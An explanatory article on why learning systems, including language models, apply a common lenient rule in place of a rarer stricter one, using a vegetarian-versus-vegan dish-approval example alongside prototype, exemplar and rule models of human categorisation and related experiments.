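# When AI systems apply a common rule in place of a rarer, stricter one

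## The error, shown on one example

A person or computer system that learns rules from examples will sometimes meet two that look alike but differ in strictness, such as an ordinary speed limit and the lower limit outside a school, or a vegetarian and a vegan diet. The *common rule* is the more permissive one, which the learner has met often in training. The *strict rule* is rarer and forbids everything the common rule forbids and more. *Conflation* is the mistake of judging cases under the strict rule as if the common rule applied. Because the two rules agree on most cases, a system that conflates them gives mostly correct verdicts, and its developers can easily miss the fault.

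Most of the systems in question are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In training, a procedure runs the network on examples (the *training data*), compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, many times over. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. A *prompt* is the input someone gives such a model on one occasion, such as a question with instructions, and it does not change the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms in much the same way.

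### An assistant that approves dishes

Suppose a caterer uses a language model to approve dishes. Each request names a diet and a dish, and the assistant answers yes or no. Vegetarians make 95% of the requests and vegans make 5%. Half of the dishes contain meat or fish, 30% contain no animal product, and 20% contain dairy, egg or honey but no other animal product. Vegetarians and vegans ask about the same mix of dishes.

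Real dietary rules fit the pattern closely. The Vegetarian Society's *Trademark Criteria* bar meat, fish, gelatine, animal rennet and other products of slaughter from anything that carries the society's vegetarian mark. The list for its vegan mark repeats all of those bans and adds dairy, eggs, honey, beeswax and lanolin. A guide for caterers from Vegetarian for Life, a British charity, puts "Anything on the vegetarian list" first among the things vegan dishes must not contain. Cheese made with animal rennet fails under both rules, so "dairy" in the example means dairy that a vegetarian may eat.

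The percentages, including the 95 to 5 split, are invented and don't describe how people eat. In January 2026 The Harris Poll asked 2,096 US adults which foods they never eat. From the answers, *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) classed 5% as vegetarian, and more than half of those (3% of all adults) as vegan. A learning system is affected by how often each rule appears in its training data, which may have little to do with how many people follow it. The diets are useful as an example because anyone can check the verdicts. They are not a known weakness of language models. *KERL* (2025) describes a recipe recommender, built on a language model, whose scores on vegan and vegetarian recipes differ by no more than 0.002 on any of four measures.

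Now let the assistant conflate the two rules, so that it treats the word "vegan" as if it were "vegetarian". Over 10,000 requests it does the following:

| Requests | Meat or fish | Only dairy, egg or honey | No animal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 vegetarian | refuses 4,750 (right) | approves 1,900 (right) | approves 2,850 (right) |
| 500 vegan | refuses 250 (right) | approves 100 (wrong) | approves 150 (right) |

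The assistant makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests, so it is right 99% of the time. It is right on 400 of the 500 vegan requests, or 80%, but wrong on all 100 vegan requests for a dish with dairy, egg or honey. Those 100 are *diagnostic cases*, which the common rule allows and the strict rule forbids, so the verdict shows which rule the assistant used. The two rules agree on the other 400 vegan requests, so a correct answer there is no evidence that the assistant has learned the vegan rule.

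A related measure is the *flip rate*, the share of diagnostic cases in which the verdict changes correctly when only the named rule changes. For example, the answer to whether someone can eat a cheese omelette should change from yes to no when the person is vegan instead of vegetarian. The conflating assistant's answer never changes, so its flip rate is zero.

The overall error is the share of requests that fall under the strict rule multiplied by the share of dishes on which the rules differ: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If vegan requests fell to 1% of the total, the overall score would rise to 99.8%, but the error rate on those requests would still be 20%. Of the 250 dishes the assistant approves for vegans, 100 (40%) contain something a vegan does not eat.

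### Why the score and the training signal barely register it

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it can be high even when a small group of cases goes badly wrong. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, illustrate this with lung cancer. If some aggressive types are less common than the others, a learning algorithm may achieve higher overall accuracy with a classifier that concentrates its errors on images of those types.

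Researchers have also measured hidden failures in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the data's labels did not identify. Performance tended to be worse on subsets that were rare, poorly labeled, only subtly different from the rest, or missing a misleading cue that usually accompanies the diagnosis. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy for men with a high body mass index was 0.89, but sensitivity (the share of true positive cases that the model detected) was only 0.10. Neither study involved a pair of rules, so they cannot show that conflation caused the failures. They do show that real systems can miss most of the positive cases in a group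 while their accuracy for that group stays near 90%.

Training can miss the same errors because it also works on an average. It reduces the *loss*, a penalty averaged over the training examples. If the training data is the 10,000 requests above, labeled with the correct verdicts, the vegetarian rule is right on 9,900 of them. A network that ignores the named diet and approves all 2,000 requests for dishes with dairy, egg or honey is right on 1,900 of those.

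A standard penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct verdict. A network that gives even odds on every request has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A network that ignores the diet, but judges the meat dishes and the plant dishes perfectly and puts a 95% probability on "approve" for the rest, has an average loss of 0.2 × (−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.040. A network can therefore achieve 94% of the possible reduction in loss without learning the vegan rule at all.

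The remaining 6% is still a signal, and a network trained for long enough on clean data may well learn it. But real data are seldom clean. If 1% of the verdicts in the training data are wrong for unrelated reasons, bad labels are as common as diagnostic cases, and a developer can't tell the two apart by the size of the error.

A developer who suspects conflation can try to strengthen the signal that distinguishes the two rules. One way is to add *contrast pairs*, which are two examples that differ only in the detail that decides which rule or verdict is right. For instance, the same omelette gets a yes for a vegetarian and a no for a vegan. Another way is *rule injection*, which gives the model the written rule in its prompt or training text.

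### Rare, similar and strict

The vegan rule is rare in the training data, resembles a common rule, and is stricter than that rule. Any of these properties could cause an assistant to fail on vegan requests, and the remedy likely to work depends on which one is responsible. Observing the failure isn't enough to identify the cause, so an experiment has to change one property while holding the other two constant.

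In the dish example, a developer could test the effect of rarity by raising vegan requests from 5% to half of the training data. To test similarity, the developer could replace the vegan diet with one that is just as rare and restrictive but shares few bans with vegetarianism. To test strictness, the developer could train on 95% vegan and 5% vegetarian requests, so that the rare rule is now the lenient one. If the assistant then refuses cheese to vegetarians as often as it once approved cheese for vegans, rarity and similarity are enough to explain the error. If it rarely refuses, strictness also contributes to the error.

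Rarity is the easiest factor to vary, and machine-learning researchers have long studied it as *class imbalance*, where some categories have far more training examples than others. Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, varied it separately from similarity. They trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of points, on artificial data sets of 25 to 6,400 points. In some runs they raised one class's share of the data from 50% to as much as 95%. In others they varied how much the two classes overlapped, from fully separable to indistinguishable.

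With enough training data, imbalance alone did almost no harm. Overlap alone lowered performance steadily, but no more than it would for the best possible classifier. Together, they did more harm than expected from their separate effects. Performance dropped suddenly once the larger class made up about 78% of the data and overlap was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that point, more data did not help. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) found, however, that imbalance lowered performance even when overlap stayed fixed, though performance again fell most steeply when both were high.

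So rarity and similarity need to be tested separately, but separate tests may miss their combined effect. These experiments also differ from the dish example because points in the overlapping part of the artificial data are ambiguous. Such a point could belong to either class, so no classifier could do better than guess. A request for a vegan omelette is not ambiguous, because the word "vegan" determines which rule applies.

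The two diets are similar even in name. According to The Vegan Society's *Key facts*, its founders coined "vegan" from the first and last letters of "vegetarian", for people then known as non-dairy vegetarians. Such resemblance can lead to error, as image-recognition research on rare classes with common lookalikes shows. Prototype, exemplar and rule models of categorisation differ on how this happens.

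*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) examines a network trained on 11 images of streetcars and 262 of buses, and on 6 of whales and 119 of dolphins. The rare-class images it got wrong produced internal patterns close to those of the common class, and the paper attributes the mistakes to visual overlap, not rarity. The comparison supports only part of that conclusion. All streetcars were equally rare, so resemblance helps explain why some failed and others did not. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same images would have failed if streetcars had been as common as buses.

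*CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives rarity a larger role. In *CUE*'s account, uneven data trigger the errors, and similarity determines which wrong category the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues took CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with text, and trained it further on images with very uneven class sizes. CLIP then misclassified many images it had previously classified correctly, especially in the rare classes, and put most of them in a related category. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to giving each image a single label, because the frequent class tends to win when related classes compete for that label.

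Neither pair of images involves strictness, since a streetcar is not a bus that meets extra conditions. The Vegan Society's *General FAQs*, however, calls veganism a stricter form of vegetarianism, and applying it means rejecting some foods that vegetarianism allows. Language models may find it hard to reject things whether or not a second rule is involved. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A judge that lenient would approve cheese for vegans without confusing the two rules, but it should also approve some meat, which an assistant that confuses them does not.

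A model's default habits may also matter. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models that write code and found that they almost always followed instructions that matched their usual way of doing a task, with a gap of 9.3 percentage points for instructions that went against it. The paper suggests that bans are harder to follow than positive instructions, presumably because the model has to suppress its usual solution. If these findings carry over from code to verdicts, the vegan rule's extra bans would be harder to follow both because they go against the model's habits and because they are bans.

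Treating vegetarians as vegans would deny some people an omelette, but treating vegans as vegetarians permits food that the stricter rule forbids, which may put someone's health at risk. In the UK, the Food Standards Agency's *FSA launches campaign highlighting risk of food labelled as vegan* reports that 54% of people who react to foods of animal origin have at least sometimes used vegan labels to judge whether packaged food is safe for them. safefood, a food-safety body in Ireland, cites another finding from the agency's research, that 62% of people who have such reactions, or who shop for someone who does, feel confident that vegan products are safe. The agency warns against relying on the label because traces of milk or egg can enter food during production. An assistant that approves a cheese omelette as vegan exposes these people to far more than traces. An accuracy score nonetheless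 counts that approval and a needless refusal as one error each.

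## What prototype, exemplar and rule models predict

Psychologists have built mathematical models of how people sort things into categories, and the models give different reasons why a learner might approve a cheese omelette for a vegan. In the dish example, the categories are allowed and forbidden, and the learner has seen the 10,000 requests with their correct verdicts. A *prototype model* compares a new request with the average allowed request and the average forbidden one. An *exemplar model* compares it with every request the learner remembers. A *rule model* tests it against a condition, such as whether the dish contains meat, and may store exceptions.

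Rule models came first, and *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998) traces them to the 1950s. They fell out of favour in the 1970s, after Eleanor Rosch argued that most natural categories have no simple definition and that some members are more typical than others. Prototype and exemplar models replaced them, but rule models returned in the 1990s in versions that allowed exceptions. Researchers still use all three. For example, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (2025) compares a newer account of human learning with one model of each kind. All three describe people, so whether a neural network behaves like any of them is a separate question.

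### Comparing a request with an average

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele had people learn to classify patterns that were distortions of an original, the prototype. People then classified the prototype more easily than other patterns from the same category, though they had never seen it, according to the abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract something like an average from the examples.

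Reed's *Pattern Recognition and Categorization* (1972) tested this idea against other formal models in four experiments. The most common strategy was to form a prototype of each category and measure how far a new pattern was from each prototype, giving more weight to the features that best separated the categories. Rosch wrote in *Principles of Categorization* that her principles were not meant as a model of how adults categorise things, though her name is often linked with prototype models.

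Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, give a standard version of the model in three steps:

- distance to a prototype = Σ w × |x − p|, where x is the item's value on a feature, p is the prototype's value and w is the weight, or attention, that the feature gets
- similarity = exp(−c × distance), where c sets how fast similarity falls with distance
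- chance of "allowed" = similarity to the allowed prototype ÷ the sum of the similarities to both prototypes

Adding up the differences feature by feature gives what mathematicians call city-block distance, because it is how far someone walks on a street grid. In the dish example, three yes-or-no features are enough: meat (or fish), dairy, and whether the request is vegan. "Dairy" again includes egg and honey, and counts as "yes" only if the dish has no meat. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the averages are:

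| | Meat | Dairy | Vegan request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 4,900 allowed requests | 0 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Average of the 5,100 forbidden requests | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| A vegan's request for a cheese omelette | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If every weight is 1, the omelette's distance is 0 + 0.61 + 0.97 = 1.58 from the allowed average and 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.93 = 2.89 from the forbidden one. With c also set to 1, the model's probability of approving it is 79%, compared with 80% for a vegetarian, so naming the stricter diet barely changes the probability.

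The model is less sure about a vegan's request for a plant dish, which it approves with a probability of 64%. This is because dairy appears in 39% of the allowed requests and only 2% of the forbidden ones. On average, dairy is a sign that a dish is allowed, and the model can't represent that dairy means the opposite for vegans.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. To refuse the omelette, the model would have to weight "vegan request" more than 25 times as heavily as meat, and it would then refuse vegans' plant dishes too. More vegan examples wouldn't be enough either. If every training request were vegan, 71% of the forbidden dishes would contain meat and 29% dairy. The omelette would be at a distance of 1 from the allowed average, which has no meat or dairy, and 1.43 from the forbidden average, so the model would still approve it.

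So the error in this model comes less from rarity than from the forbidden average, which merges two different reasons for refusing a dish. Meat is by far the more common reason. Hutchinson and colleagues make the general point that a prototype model cannot predict good performance on both ordinary items and exceptions, which are items closer to the other category's prototype. A vegan's omelette is one such exception.

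A model that keeps several averages per category could avoid the error by storing a separate average for dairy dishes requested as vegan. Clustering models such as SUSTAIN, which Wills reviews in *Models of Categorization*, can do this.

### Comparing a request with remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling similar items and how those were classified, without needing an average. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1, so one large difference can outweigh many resemblances. Their example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in many ways but is not alive, so nobody classes it as a person.

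Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extended the theory to features that vary by degree. It uses the same distance and similarity formulas as the prototype model, but applies them to every stored example:

chance of "forbidden" = summed similarity to the forbidden examples ÷ summed similarity to all examples

Because exp(−(a + b)) equals exp(−a) × exp(−b), adding distances has the same effect as multiplying similarities.

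The theory predicts trouble for any item whose nearest neighbours belong to the other category. For a vegan's omelette, those neighbours are vegetarians' omelettes, which have the same ingredients and the opposite verdict. The training data contain 19 vegetarian requests for a dairy dish (all allowed) for each vegan one (all forbidden). Suppose that only dairy dishes are similar enough to matter, and that a difference in the named diet adds a distance D. A vegan's omelette then has a similarity of 1 to the vegan example and exp(−D) to each of the 19 vegetarian ones:

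chance of "forbidden" = 1 ÷ (1 + 19 × exp(−D))

At D = 1 this is 12.5%, so the model conflates the rules seven times out of eight. At D = 5 it is 89%. The two verdicts are equally likely when D = ln 19, or about 2.9. If vegans made only 1% of the requests, they would be equally likely at D = ln 99, or about 4.6, so the model needs a sharper distinction to apply a rarer rule as often.

Counting only dairy dishes is a simplification. If the model stores all 10,000 requests and a difference in meat or in dairy counts as a distance of 1, the chance of "forbidden" is 25% at D = 1 and 65% at D = 5. The break-even point rises to about 3.4, but the model still goes from mostly wrong to mostly right as D grows.

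D is the weight on the diet multiplied by c, so it grows when the learner pays more attention to the diet, which researchers call *selective attention*, or tells all examples apart more sharply. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, used the same 16 items in four categorisation tasks and found that the model's accurate predictions depended on letting attention shift from task to task.

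In the dish example, a learner has little reason to attend to the diet. Meat alone nearly determines the correct answer, which is "no" for every dish with meat and "yes" for 98% of the rest. Diet is much less predictive, since vegetarians get a "yes" half of the time and vegans 30% of the time. A learner that divides its attention by how useful each feature is on its own will concentrate on meat. Medin and Schaffer expected this to affect memory as well. In their account, someone testing whether colour decides the category may store little about shape. A learner watching for meat could likewise fail to store who asked.

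Learning from mistakes can shift attention to the diet, but slowly. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993) describes ALCOVE, a neural network that the psychologist John Kruschke built on the generalized context model. ALCOVE adjusts its attention weights after each example to reduce its error. Once it handles the other requests well, only one request in 100 shows that the diet deserves more weight.

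Forgetting should bring the error back. Medin and Schaffer model forgetting as a rise in the similarity between items that differ. In one of their examples, raising this similarity from 0.10 to 0.40 lowers the predicted accuracy on a previously learned item from 91% to 63%. The same change in the similarity between the two diets would cut the chance of refusing a vegan's omelette from 34% to 12%.

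These predictions assume that each of the 19 vegetarian requests leaves a separate memory. If the learner stored each distinct combination of diet and ingredients only once, the ratio would be 1 to 1, rarity would have no effect, and the model would refuse the omelette 73% of the time even at D = 1. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that their theory didn't yet specify how people learn and store examples.

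### A simple rule and its exceptions

Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people form simple rules and remember occasional exceptions. Their model, RULEX, searches for a rule in stages, and chance makes the outcome differ from learner to learner.

RULEX first looks for a perfect rule that uses one feature, and drops each candidate at its first mistake. "Forbid meat" is wrong only when a vegan asks for a dairy dish, which happens in one request in 100. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*, worked out how long a flawed rule lasts at this stage. If requests arrive at random, the chance that "forbid meat" first fails on request t is 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1). The rule lasts 100 requests on average, and has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without a mistake.

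When no single feature gives a perfect rule, RULEX tries imperfect ones. In Palmeri and Nosofsky's description, the learner abandons a rule if its accuracy falls below a lax threshold of about 60%. After a trial period, the learner adopts the rule permanently if it also passes a stricter threshold. In their best fit to data from students, the strict threshold varied between 60% and 80%. "Forbid meat" is right 99% of the time, so it passes easily. The best rule based on dairy alone is right 69% of the time, and the best rule based on diet alone is right 51% of the time.

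RULEX can also try rules that combine two features, before or after the imperfect ones. None of these two-feature rules is more than 99% accurate here, because the correct rule needs all three features. It forbids a dish if the dish contains meat, or if the dish contains dairy and the request is vegan. A learner who adopts "forbid meat" can therefore become fully accurate only by storing exceptions.

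RULEX starts storing exceptions once it has settled on a rule. When a request contradicts the rule, the learner records the feature that the rule used and has some chance of recording each of the others. In Palmeri and Nosofsky's fit, that chance varied between 30% and 65%. The useful exception here is "no meat, dairy, vegan: forbid", which requires recording both dairy and the diet. If the two chances are independent, the learner records both after 9% to 42% of its mistakes. Since it makes a mistake only once in 100 requests, it would need roughly 240 to 1,100 requests on average to record the right exception, and more if it sometimes failed to store what it had recorded. Navarro's version includes such failures and makes them more likely as exceptions accumulate.

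An exception that leaves out a condition causes wrong refusals. A learner that records only "no meat, vegan: forbid" will refuse vegans' plant dishes, and one that records only "no meat, dairy: forbid" will refuse vegetarians' omelettes. RULEX discards an exception that later produces an error, so these incomplete exceptions don't last. But a single omelette wrongly labeled "allowed" for a vegan would make it discard the correct exception too.

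The learner checks its exceptions before its rule. It approves every dairy dish for vegans until it stores the right exception, then refuses them all. Its flip rate therefore jumps from 0 to 100%, whereas in the exemplar model the rate can rise gradually with attention or with the number of vegan examples.

Nosofsky and Palmeri considered RULEX insufficient on its own and aimed for a hybrid that also includes memory for examples. Their 1998 version already lets an exception apply to items that resemble it. A learner who has stored the vegan omelette could then refuse a vegan's cheese sandwich without having seen one. If the learner pays too little attention to diet, the exception will also spread to vegetarians and cause the opposite mistake. Wills's review covers other hybrids, such as COVIS, which pairs a system for explicit rules with one that learns by gradual association.

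### What would fix the error

The models make different predictions about which remedy would work. The table shows each model's probability of refusing a vegan's omelette when the training data are 5% vegan, when they are half vegan, and when they are 5% vegan but differences in diet count five times as much. The exemplar figures use only dairy dishes.

| Model | 5% vegan | 50% vegan | 5% vegan, diet counts five times as much |
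|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 21% | 33% | 24% |
| Exemplar | 12.5% | 73% | 89% |
| Rule, before storing the exception | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule, after storing the exception | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More examples of the strict rule help an exemplar learner refuse vegans' omelettes, but they also make it wrongly refuse more of vegetarians' omelettes. With half of the requests vegan and D = 1, the model wrongly refuses 27% of vegetarians' omelettes. To refuse 95% of vegans' omelettes without paying more attention to the diet, it would need about 88% of its training requests to be vegan, and it would then refuse 72% of vegetarians' omelettes. Raising D to 5 avoids this tradeoff. With 5% of requests vegan, the model then refuses fewer than one in 2,000 of vegetarians' omelettes.

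An exemplar learner therefore benefits most from training examples that draw its attention to the diet. A contrast pair does this directly. Extra vegan requests for meat dishes help much less, because the diet makes no difference to their verdict.

Extra vegan requests help a rule learner for another reason. When half of the requests are vegan, "forbid meat" is still 90% accurate, so RULEX would still adopt it. But one request in 10 now contradicts the rule, instead of one in 100, so the learner has ten times as many chances to store the exception. Drawing attention to the diet also helps. If the learner always recorded the diet, 30% to 65% of its mistakes would yield the right exception, compared with 9% to 42% otherwise.

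A written rule fits most naturally into a rule model, where it could supply the missing exception without any examples. An exemplar model has no direct way to represent a sentence such as "vegans do not eat dairy". Medin and Schaffer represent a person's hypotheses through their effect on attention and memory, so in their theory the sentence would help only if it made the learner attend to the diet. Even if it attended to the diet, a prototype learner would still need a separate average for the dairy dishes that vegans cannot eat.

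### Telling the models apart

A developer who knew which model described a system could choose the remedy accordingly, but the failure alone is not enough to identify the model. If a group of learners refuses 12.5% of vegans' omelettes, each could be an exemplar learner with D = 1, or one in eight could have stored the exception while the others apply "forbid meat" to everyone.

Palmeri and Nosofsky had this problem when students sorted drawings of rocketships. RULEX and ALCOVE each accounted for about 99% of the variation in the average answers. The models differed more on how often individuals gave each pattern of answers across seven new drawings, where RULEX accounted for 68% of the variation and ALCOVE for 51%. Each missed a common pattern that the other predicted. In the dish example, the equivalent would be to look at each trained system separately, because an average over several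 systems could hide an all-or-nothing split.

An exemplar learner can produce a nearly all-or-nothing split, so even that pattern does not show that a system learned a rule. Many versions of the generalized context model raise the summed similarities to a power, which pushes the probability of each verdict closer to 0 or 1. With a power of 3, the chance of refusing a vegan's omelette falls from 12.5% to 0.3% at D = 1, and rises from 89% to 99.8% at D = 5. Navarro shows in *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* that the power can represent a change in how the learner decides, in how it measures similarity to a category, or in what it has stored.

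Nosofsky and Johansen argue that one exemplar model can explain many results that other researchers took as evidence for rules or prototypes, provided that attention and sensitivity change with the task. This breadth is a strength if the changes follow from known principles of learning. If researchers can choose the values afterwards to match the results, the fit mostly shows that the model is flexible. Hybrid models face the same objection, because researchers can attribute an awkward result to whichever of the model's systems fits it.

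Changes over time are also ambiguous. Learners who get exceptions wrong early in training and right later seem to move from prototypes to exemplars, but *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reproduces this shift with a single model that is neither a prototype nor an exemplar model. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise found that an exemplar model with forgetting could produce changes in fit that other researchers had interpreted as a change in strategy. Most of the difference in fit came from the exceptions, because the models make similar predictions about everything else. Similarly, in the dish example, requests other than the diagnostic cases provide little evidence about which model is right.

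The models are still testable. Myung, Pitt and Navarro, in *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype model?*, found that the extra power makes the exemplar model more complex but does not necessarily let it imitate a prototype model. Statistical methods that penalise complexity could distinguish the two well, whatever the design of the experiment. A prototype model with one average per verdict also cannot explain a learner that reliably gets every kind of request right, including vegans' omelettes.

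The strictness test, in which 95% of training requests are vegan and 5% are vegetarian, is more informative. With D = 1 and only dairy dishes counted, the exemplar model makes the opposite mistake and refuses 87.5% of vegetarians' omelettes. The prototype model approves omelettes for both groups, because most forbidden dishes still contain meat. In RULEX, the result depends on which rules the learner tries first. "Forbid meat" is now right on 81% of requests, so a learner who starts with one-feature rules may accept it. A learner who starts with two-feature rules can find "forbid meat and dairy", which is right on 99%.

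So a system might rarely refuse cheese to vegetarians in this test even if strict rules are no harder for it to apply. A prototype learner with no bias against refusing would behave the same way because of how it averages examples, and a rule learner with no such bias might do so because "forbid meat" is the simpler rule.

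## Experiments on people who learn rare categories and exceptions

Psychologists have often taught people categories in which a few members look like members of another category. They use people's responses to those members to test the prototype, exemplar and rule models. The experiments below are relevant to rarity and resemblance, two of the three properties that make the vegan rule hard, but none of them used one rule that was stricter than another.

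### Resemblance affects people who know the rule

Allen and Brooks (1991), in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, taught people a rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals and let them practise on a few. Although the rule settled every case, people often misjudged new animals that closely resembled a practice animal from the other category. Similarly, someone who knows what vegans eat might approve an omelette for a vegan because it looks like many omelettes that were fine for other diners.

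*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes a tougher test by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues. In earlier studies, items looked alike partly because of features that the rule mentioned. Hahn's group varied only features that the rule ignored. They gave people a rule that named three features, for example that members of category A had a cross in the middle, a curly line on top and inverted triangles at the sides. People saw 12 objects that fitted the rule, three times each, and then judged 96 new ones. Half of the new objects fitted the rule, and half shared irrelevant features, such as body shape, with some of the original 12.

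People made few mistakes (5% to 9%), but the irrelevant features still affected them. When an object fitted the rule, they accepted it 62 milliseconds faster if it looked familiar. The difference was 114 milliseconds in another version of the experiment, where people were told after each answer whether it was right. Brumby and Hahn simulated a learner that could either apply the rule or compare each object with remembered ones. Feedback taught the simulated learner to rely on the rule, and its difference was only 34 milliseconds, whereas people apparently could not stop comparing objects even when it didn't help.

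Comparing objects with familiar ones slowed people down more than it misled them. In the version without feedback, they wrongly rejected more of the unfamiliar-looking objects that fitted the rule, but they did not wrongly accept significantly more rule-breaking objects when those looked familiar. Approving an omelette for a vegan corresponds to wrongly accepting a familiar-looking object. However, the omelette case is closer to the earlier kind of experiment, because the omelette resembles an allowed dish in its ingredients, which are what the rule is about.

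### People learn exceptions late

An assistant trained only on verdicts has to work out the rule for itself. People who learn that way can take a long time to get exceptions right. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) asked students to sort 14 nonsense words into two groups, one centred on "gafuzi" and the other on "wysero". In one version, each group contained its central word, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that was one letter away from the other group's central word. For example, "wysezo" belonged with "gafuzi". Students heard a whoop after a right answer and a buzz after a wrong one. They saw all 14 words in random order before any word was repeated.

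In the second experiment, 16 students practised this version for 560 trials. They soon did well on the central words, but for more than 200 trials they put the exceptions in the wrong group about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one. By then each exception had come up 16 times. In the dish example, where one request in 100 is diagnostic, a learner would need about 1,600 requests to see 16 diagnostic ones.

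The students eventually learned the exceptions, and their accuracy over all the words reached 86%. A student who got every ordinary word right and every exception wrong would also have scored 86% (12 words out of 14). As with the assistant, the exceptions had to be scored separately to tell whether someone had learned them.

Each group had only one exception, but each exception appeared as often as any other word, so low frequency cannot explain why students kept getting them wrong. A 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, which *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* simulates, supports the same conclusion. In it, 108 people learned the members of two clubs from cards that gave each person's age, education and marital status. Some typical members appeared once and others ten times. People recognised the frequent ones better, but did not consistently classify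 them better. Seeing a member rarely did little to hinder classification if that member resembled the rest of the club, while the students were slow to learn exceptions that resembled the wrong group, even with frequent practice.

With fewer items, the long period of misclassification disappeared. Smith and Minda gave other students eight four-letter words, again with some closer to the other category's central word. These students improved on central and exceptional words together. Line drawings of bugs produced the same contrast between large and small sets. Eight items are easier to memorise than 14, but the smaller categories were also less distinct from each other, which gives a learner less reason to rely on an average. The experiments changed the number of items and the distinctness of the categories at the same time, so they cannot show which mattered more.

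### Whether people switch from averages to memories

Smith and Minda concluded that people start by comparing words with a prototype and later rely on remembered examples. For the students with 14 words and two exceptions, the prototype model fitted the first 168 trials better, with an average error of 0.47 against 0.56 for the exemplar model. The exemplar model fitted the last 168 trials much better, with an average error of 0.30 against 0.65. In the first experiment, simple rules based on one or two letters fitted much worse than either model.

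The basic exemplar model fails early on because a stored exception matches itself perfectly, which gives the model some support for the correct answer. When Smith and Minda set the model to match the students' success on central words, it overestimated their accuracy on exceptions by an average of 44%.

An exemplar model can avoid this failure by raising the summed similarities to a power. Smith and Minda objected that this merely lets it imitate the prototype model. In their simulations, it did so most closely at a power of about 3, close to the 3.4 that best fitted the students' early answers. They called the modified model "a prototype in exemplar clothing". They accepted that either description could fit the early data, but preferred the prototype description because they found it more illuminating.

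That preference is open to dispute. An exemplar model with the extra power explains the whole course of learning with one process, whereas Smith and Minda's alternative mixes prototypes, memorised words and guessing in proportions that change over time. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* presents a third possibility, a single model that also reproduces the shift. The model is a version of an older system called Cobweb. It arranges what it has learned in a hierarchy of concepts and combines predictions from several of them.

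Changing how often items appear can also reverse the trend. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, repeated the word experiment online with 60 people in each condition. When every word kept appearing equally often, accuracy rose from 62% to 73% and the exemplar model's advantage grew, as Smith and Minda had found. In the other condition, each new word appeared often at first and then at increasingly long intervals, as words do in newspaper headlines. Accuracy fell from 92% soon after a word was introduced to 81% much later, and the exemplar model's advantage shrank.

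So people's shift from averages to remembered examples can reverse. They rely on particular examples while those examples are easy to recall, and can stop doing so for a case that becomes rarer. Medin and Schaffer's account of forgetting implies the same for a vegan's omelette. However, Devraj and colleagues measured average accuracy over all words, so the drop from 92% to 81% does not show that accuracy fell most for exceptions.

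A second experiment varied the number of exceptions among the 14 words. As the number rose from none to two to four, accuracy fell and the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew. With no exceptions, the two models fitted almost equally well throughout. A learner has little need to remember particular examples until an average starts to give wrong answers. In the dish example, that happens only when vegans ask for dairy.

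### When people choose the rarer category

In the experiments described so far, people tended to give the common answer when a case resembled common ones. The main counter-evidence is the *inverse base-rate effect*, in which people choose the rarer of two categories when the evidence conflicts. Medin and Edelson reported it in 1988, and *Hearing hooves, thinking zebras* (Don, Worthy and Livesey, 2021) reviews the research since then.

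People in these experiments usually play a doctor. Patients with symptoms A and B always have one disease, and patients with symptoms A and C always have another. The first disease is three times as common. People learn this one patient at a time, then diagnose new combinations of symptoms without feedback. If a patient has only A, they tend to choose the common disease, which is sensible. If a patient has B and C, most choose the rare disease, although B and C are equally reliable signs and the common disease is more likely. If a patient has all three symptoms, they usually lean towards the common disease, but in some experiments they slightly preferred the rare one.

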